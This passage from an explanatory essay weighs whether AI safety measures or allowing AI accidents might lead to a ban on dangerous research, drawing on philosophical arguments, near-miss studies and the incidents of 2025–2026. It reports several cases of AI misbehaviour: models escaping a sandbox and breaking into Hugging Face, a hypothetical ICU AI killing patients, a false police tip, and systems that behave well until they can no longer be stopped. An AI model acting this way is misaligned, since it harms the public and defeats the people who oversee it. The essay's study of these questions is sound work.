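Another reply is that we could limit the damage from failures instead of trying to prevent every one, as a safety net would help the climber however far she fell. If this worked, the second premise would be false. Cappelen and colleagues answer that these measures rely on the same fallible people and devices, and that undoing damage is harder than preventing it. They add that the measures may make the timing of failures less predictable, which matters if damage grows quickly. Suppose the death toll of a failure rises tenfold every two years. A failure equally likely to happen in year 2 or year 6 would then kill about five times as many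 people, on average, as one certain to happen in year 4.

That calculation is right, but they give no reason to think that limiting damage usually spreads failures out in this way. They also concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would make the climber less likely to fall, and she could grab them to slow herself if she did. They accept that adding handles could be a great idea even if it led her to climb higher. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when they cut their models' internet access during training or testing, because a model without live access can do less damage outside the company if it misbehaves. The argument is more convincing against measures that only make a system reliable enough for people to trust it with more power.

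### What happens after the first fall?

Some people accept that safety measures would make the first failure worse but think a worse failure would teach more. A climber may change how she climbs after breaking her ankle but not after getting a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if you should withhold chalk, the safety measure in this analogy, on one climb, you should withhold it on every climb, so the prospect of later climbs makes no difference. They also expect people to apply the lessons too slowly. But they admit they have no conclusive argument against someone who thinks that only the more serious fall would end all climbing for good.

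Their answer doesn't account for how much would remain after an AI disaster. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, but AI developers could carry on from close to where they had stopped, because the chips, published research and trained engineers would mostly still exist. The next failure would then involve more powerful AI than the first, with or without safety measures.

Suppose AI fails every two years, and each failure kills ten times as many people as the last. Safety measures would prevent the first three failures but not the fourth.

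| Deaths | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety measures | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million | 20 million | 22.2 million |
| With safety measures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 million | 20 million |

With safety measures, the first failure is 1,000 times worse, but there are 2.2 million fewer deaths in total. Withholding the measures saves lives on average only if the disaster in year 2 has more than a 10 per cent chance of ending dangerous development permanently. If the measures also made the last disaster a tenth less likely, that chance would have to exceed 19 per cent.

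Cappelen and colleagues discuss a case in which total harm clearly matters more than the size of the first disaster. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first disaster much larger, because the town is then the first place destroyed, but you should obviously save it anyway. They reply that AI may be different, because nobody can be sure the larger disaster is inevitable, and a smaller one might lead people to take precautions. That is fair, but the case for withholding safety then depends on whether small disasters prevent larger ones, and none of the four premises establishes that.

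The climber also differs from an AI company because she risks her own safety. An AI company that left out a safeguard would risk the lives of other people, to whom it owes reasonable care. A carmaker that expects good brakes to encourage speeding still may not fit bad ones. Anyone who believes that people have a right not to be endangered already has a reason to qualify the fourth premise, though Cappelen and colleagues think it would be "a bit desperate" to escape the argument by rejecting it.

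A third choice, besides giving the climber chalk or refusing it, is to persuade her to come down. The three philosophers mention a ban on some AI research as one policy their argument might support.

### Turning an accident into a ban

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* explains how a disaster might lead to such a ban. The paper describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful systems, or humanity might ban research into them. If such systems do exist, they might have goals that don't require destroying us, or people might be able to detect and disable the dangerous ones. A ban is difficult because countries and companies are racing each other and many people don't believe in the danger. A bad enough accident could convince the doubters and give the competitors an obvious moment to agree to a ban.

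In one of its scenarios, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody stops companies from building stronger systems, and in 2040 one of these gets past the old safeguards and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, governments might have acted in time. Most accidents would do little to bring about a ban, and preventing them saves people from harm, so the three philosophers don't conclude that we should let every accident happen. They think safety researchers should also practise accident leveraging, which means working to turn an accident or near accident into a ban on dangerous research.

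This is hard to object to as a plan for what to do after an accident. American reformers did much the same after the poisonous medicine of 1937, and Congress passed a law that protected later patients. But *AI Survival Stories* also suggests that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before release, since liability prevents fewer accidents. Supporters who chose liability for that reason would be choosing it partly because it let more people get hurt.

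Sterri and Skjelbred object that nobody has shown it to be permissible to accept a smaller disaster in order to bring about a ban, because the harm would be serious and the ban might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also doubt that this strategy would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable technical fault, and a very large one might come too late. The most dangerous systems might also behave well until people can no longer stop them, as Yudkowsky fears, so there might be no warning shot.

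In their response to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they don't support causing accidents, and that accident leveraging doesn't mean allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They point out that nobody does everything possible to prevent accidents, so raising the chance of one can't be enough to count as allowing it. They think that someone typically allows an accident when she knows she could have prevented it and people would ordinarily expect her to help.

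This defence works for a campaigner who, instead of testing models, drafts a law to propose after an accident. It doesn't work for a regulator, whose job is to protect the public. If she rejects licensing because it would prevent too many accidents, she may not know which accident she could have stopped, but she has still left people less protected in the hope that some of them will be hurt.

Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes a regulator who enforces safety rules loosely because she thinks only an accident will produce a ban. The regulator intends the harm to benefit other people, so she seems to use the victims as a mere means. If she enforced the rules loosely to promote economic growth instead, the doctrine of double effect might excuse her. But then she would have no plan for an accident large enough to cause a ban and small enough to survive, and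 Vredenburgh concludes that humanity's survival would depend largely on luck.

The philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred propose using the anger of people who lose their jobs to AI. If automation happened quickly enough, workers around the world might demand a ban on more powerful systems. They suggest that speeding up automation and opposing policies that soften its effects might even help. They think this is less objectionable than letting people die in accidents, because it is normally permissible for firms to replace workers with machines.

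Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that it would work. The Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in the early 19th century, failed to stop mechanisation, and American workers have little influence over Chinese policy. The philosophers' best counterexample is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol because of an old law inspired by worries about automation. The moral defence is also weaker than it looks. Sterri and Skjelbred say automation is usually permissible largely because almost everyone eventually gains from it, but they want to stop the most powerful AI before it can bring many of those gains.

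### Hoping for a disaster, or causing one

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause the development of the most advanced AI. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), she criticises allies who say that "we just have to hope for warning shots". She finds it callous to hope for the kind of disaster she is trying to prevent. She also thinks this hope draws people away from the slow work of persuasion, without which a disaster would probably teach the public very little.

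Elmore's example is an AI system that runs machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and some people would suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, most of the public would have lost interest, and the rest might be arguing about end-of-life care. Elmore thinks that people heed a warning only if they already understand what such an event would mean and what they should do about it.

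Some readers of Elmore's essay replied that campaigners could instead hope for a "window of opportunity", meaning any moment when politicians are paying attention. This is an improvement, because a window can open without anyone being hurt. Elmore says the launch of ChatGPT was such a moment for her.

Causing a disaster on purpose is worse than hoping for one. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks advanced AI may be impossible to control, has argued against deliberately causing AI failures, even to make people take the danger seriously. Such failures would harm innocent people and might not work. People have already lived through many AI failures without giving up the technology, and each one they survive can leave them less alarmed by the next.

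Another practical problem with deliberate failures is that the truth could come out. An accident alarms people about AI because they believe a system went wrong. If they learned that a campaigner had caused it, they would have good reason to fear campaigners instead, and to doubt reports of real accidents. The same applies to faking an accident, which *AI Survival Stories* mentions as a possible way to bring about a ban. Researchers can show that a model is dangerous by testing it in a closed laboratory and publishing what it did. This may frighten people less than a disaster would, but it doesn't require hurting or deceiving anyone.

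### Do people learn from close calls and disasters?

People often find close calls reassuring. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports experiments in which students and NASA staff rated a manager whose decisions had led to a space mission's success, its failure, or a near miss in which luck had prevented failure. They rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success. In further experiments, participants who received information about earlier near misses made riskier choices than those who didn't, because the danger felt smaller to them.

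But how people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A hurricane that turns away from a town can be described either way, and so can the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police, which did no harm because it was marked as spam.

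These were mostly decisions in experiments, but *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined a real industry, American airlines, which had become extremely safe. The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) reports that airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents, but improved after near misses only when there were obvious signs of serious risk. Madsen said airlines still paid more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world.

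This supports the idea that harm teaches organisations things they would otherwise ignore. It doesn't show that harm is necessary, because airlines learned from the near misses they recognised as dangerous. Organisations can also make this recognition more likely. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that international aviation rules require blame-free investigations of near misses. In AI, by contrast, official definitions and databases differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy reporting channels for AI near misses, protection for people who raise concerns, and a routine for turning each report into new tests or rules.

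Even an enormous disaster may not lead to much prevention. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, COVID-19 caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have taken surprisingly few steps to prepare for the next pandemic, such as stockpiling protective equipment or cleaning indoor air.

Gain-of-function research is an even closer comparison with AI. In some of this research, scientists make a virus more dangerous or easier to spread to learn how to defend people against it. In 2014 US government laboratories mishandled anthrax, bird flu and smallpox. Nobody died, but that October the government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, and it kept the pause in place for three years. After COVID-19 began, more than five years passed before a president ordered a similar pause. President Trump's order of May 2025 covered dangerous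 federally funded research. It couldn't stop research that other governments paid for, and it didn't immediately restrict private research.

Laboratory accidents that killed nobody led to a pause in funding within months, while a pandemic that killed millions led to one only after years. The accidents had an obvious cause and the government could easily stop its own funding, whereas people still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. A larger AI disaster might not be more persuasive either, because its cause could also be unclear. If an AI system helped a terrorist design a virus, investigators might never learn that AI was involved.

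*AI Survival Stories* gives examples of accidents that held back a technology, including the Hindenburg airship fire of 1937 and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Although nobody was injured at Three Mile Island, the accident helped slow the building of American nuclear plants for decades. But this wasn't clearly good for safety, because many places burned coal instead of building reactors, and air pollution kills far more people than nuclear accidents do. A frightening accident can lead people to restrict a technology and use a more dangerous one instead.

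A smaller disaster can also lead governments and companies to develop AI faster. *Warning shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as a warning that made people act. The United States responded by putting much more effort into the space race. If a rival's AI caused a disaster, a government might likewise decide it needed stronger AI of its own. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that AI companies might respond to an AI-designed bioweapon by asking to build defensive AI as quickly as possible. It adds that a system capable of killing everyone wouldn't make clumsy mistakes first, so any warning would come from a much weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson.

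Another essay called *Warning shots* is more hopeful, because an AI catastrophe would kill politicians too. They could usually wait for a disaster before acting because it didn't threaten their own lives, but once they understand that this one would, they may act without waiting for a warning. That is possible, but nuclear war would also kill politicians, and several governments still keep thousands of nuclear weapons between them.

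### What people did after the incidents of 2025 and 2026

AI has now had several serious incidents of its own. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding tool to run most of a hacking campaign with little human help. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* quotes the company's argument that it should keep building such models because the abilities useful to attackers also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". Anthropic may well be right about defence, since the people who protect computer networks need good tools, but its response shows how an incident can become an argument for more AI instead of producing support for a ban.

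In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards weren't good enough for its models. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety in November 2026 cited this decision among its reasons for calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

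Anthropic's argument is reasonable if its pause would have no effect on its competitors. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody will pause. The argument also weakens the case for early release, which depends on developers being willing to stop when they learn something alarming.

OpenAI briefly paused some of its model training twice in 2026. That summer, several of its models escaped containment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Philosophy News' *When AI Escapes the Sandbox*. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. After a research model later gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

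OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes what changed after that. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in their containment. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also make an evidence-based argument that a model is safe, and the company reviews each model before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

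These pauses are the best evidence so far that a survivable AI failure can make a developer stop and improve its safeguards. As far as anyone knows, nobody died in the incidents that led to them, yet OpenAI learned how to contain its models better. It then went back to making its models more powerful. Supporters of iterative deployment hope for this outcome, but people who want accidents to lead to a ban would consider it a failure.

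Governments also became more active. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. By early December the Senate had three bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models. No one can say how much of this was a response to the incidents, because the models had also become much more capable and the public was already worried. None of these measures was a ban, and Congress hadn't passed the bills.

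Some countries may still be unable to learn much from their own incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives criteria for judging how well countries report AI incidents, including whether their rules explicitly cover near misses and whether officials have published records of how they handled specific cases. In a country without such records, many warnings may never become known outside the company involved.

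The record of 2026 suggests that people will act before thousands have died. But it gives little reason to hope that a disaster would end dangerous development permanently. In the example above, withholding safety measures would need a 10 per cent chance of achieving that. A disaster that killed 10,000 people might have a much stronger effect than any of these incidents, but COVID-19 killed more than 1,000 times as many, so a high death toll doesn't guarantee a lasting end to dangerous development.

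### If the stakes are almost infinite

Someone could accept all this and still argue for allowing a disaster. Suppose that letting 10,000 people die has only a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to a ban that prevents human extinction. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, that saves eight lives on average, far fewer than the 10,000 lost. But extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has used 10<sup>16</sup> as an estimate of how many people could live on Earth in the future. If all those lives count, the same tiny chance saves ten million lives on average, or 1,000 for each person who dies.

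With numbers this large, expected value can justify almost any smaller harm. Yudkowsky named a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands your money and says that if you refuse, he will use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. You don't believe him, but you can't be certain he is lying. If the number he names is large enough, paying has the higher expected value.

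Yudkowsky doesn't think the danger from AI depends on tiny probabilities like these, and he has a point, because many experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several per cent or more. But the case for accepting a particular disaster depends on the chance that it would prevent a catastrophe, which could still be tiny.

Treating extinction as infinitely bad makes the problem worse. A safeguard that halves the chance of extinction and one that cuts it by one in a trillion would then both have infinite expected value, so we couldn't use expected value to explain why the first is better.

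One response is to limit how bad any outcome can be. If extinction is at most a million times as bad as a disaster that kills 10,000 people, allowing the disaster makes sense only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. This limit treats extinction as no worse than ten billion deaths, which is not much more than the number of people alive today. It prevents tiny reductions in extinction risk from justifying such a disaster, but anyone who cares about future generations will wonder why losing another billion lives would not make extinction worse.

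Another response is to ignore extremely small probabilities, as most people do when they cross the road without thinking about falling aircraft. But small risks add up over a long series of releases, so a company could ignore each one and still run a large risk of catastrophe overall. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, finds the same problem in the precautionary principle, which may permit each small step towards dangerous AI but forbid all of them together. So we have to apply any threshold for ignoring risks to a whole policy. If we judge a policy of letting disasters happen whenever they might help, we also have to count the victims of every disaster, including the disasters that changed nothing.

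We can also question whether a disaster would make a catastrophe even slightly less likely. It might lead to a ban, but it might instead start a race to build defensive AI, or keep governments too busy to regulate anything. If we have no good evidence about which is more likely, multiplying our guess by 10<sup>16</sup> only makes the guess seem more important. This objection doesn't apply when we have clear evidence that a disaster would reduce the risk, even slightly.

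These responses don't depend on the victims' rights. Many people who believe in rights think rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. On this view, which philosophers call threshold deontology, you may not kill one innocent person to save two, but perhaps you may kill one to save a million. A threshold alone doesn't solve the problem of enormous stakes, because a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10<sup>16</sup> people equals ten million expected lives saved, which would pass. The benefit must therefore be close to certain as well as very large, and there must be no less harmful way to get it.

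Courts have applied similar conditions. In *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), the Supreme Court of California excused an official who blew up a man's house to stop a fire from spreading through San Francisco. The fire was already close and would have destroyed the house anyway. Judges have been much stricter about sacrificing lives. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner before terrorists could use it as a weapon. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, and it also doubted that officials on the ground could know enough about what was happening in the plane.

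Many people would find a requirement of near-certainty too rigid in some cases. Suppose that allowing a disaster that killed 10,000 people really did have a 40 per cent chance of saving all 8 billion of us. That would save 3.2 billion people on average, or 320,000 for each person who died, but the requirement would still forbid it. Any exact threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, you may sacrifice someone to save 1,000 people but not to save 999.

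A more flexible rule could accept a lower probability when the stakes are higher, but never one below some minimum, such as one in ten. It would allow the 40 per cent case and still reject the one-in-a-billion case, however many future people the calculation included. The minimum would be arbitrary too, but so are speed limits, and we don't usually consider that a reason to abolish them.

The rule should also be stricter for someone who causes a disaster than for someone who fails to prevent one, and stricter for a regulator or developer with a duty to protect people than for a bystander. It wouldn't restrict campaigners who use a past accident, because they aren't sacrificing anyone. A regulator who let a preventable disaster happen would have to show that a lasting ban was at least a realistic prospect and that nothing less harmful could produce one. Nobody could show that now, because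 small incidents have already led to pauses and new safeguards, and even COVID-19 didn't lead to a worldwide ban on the research that some people blame for it.
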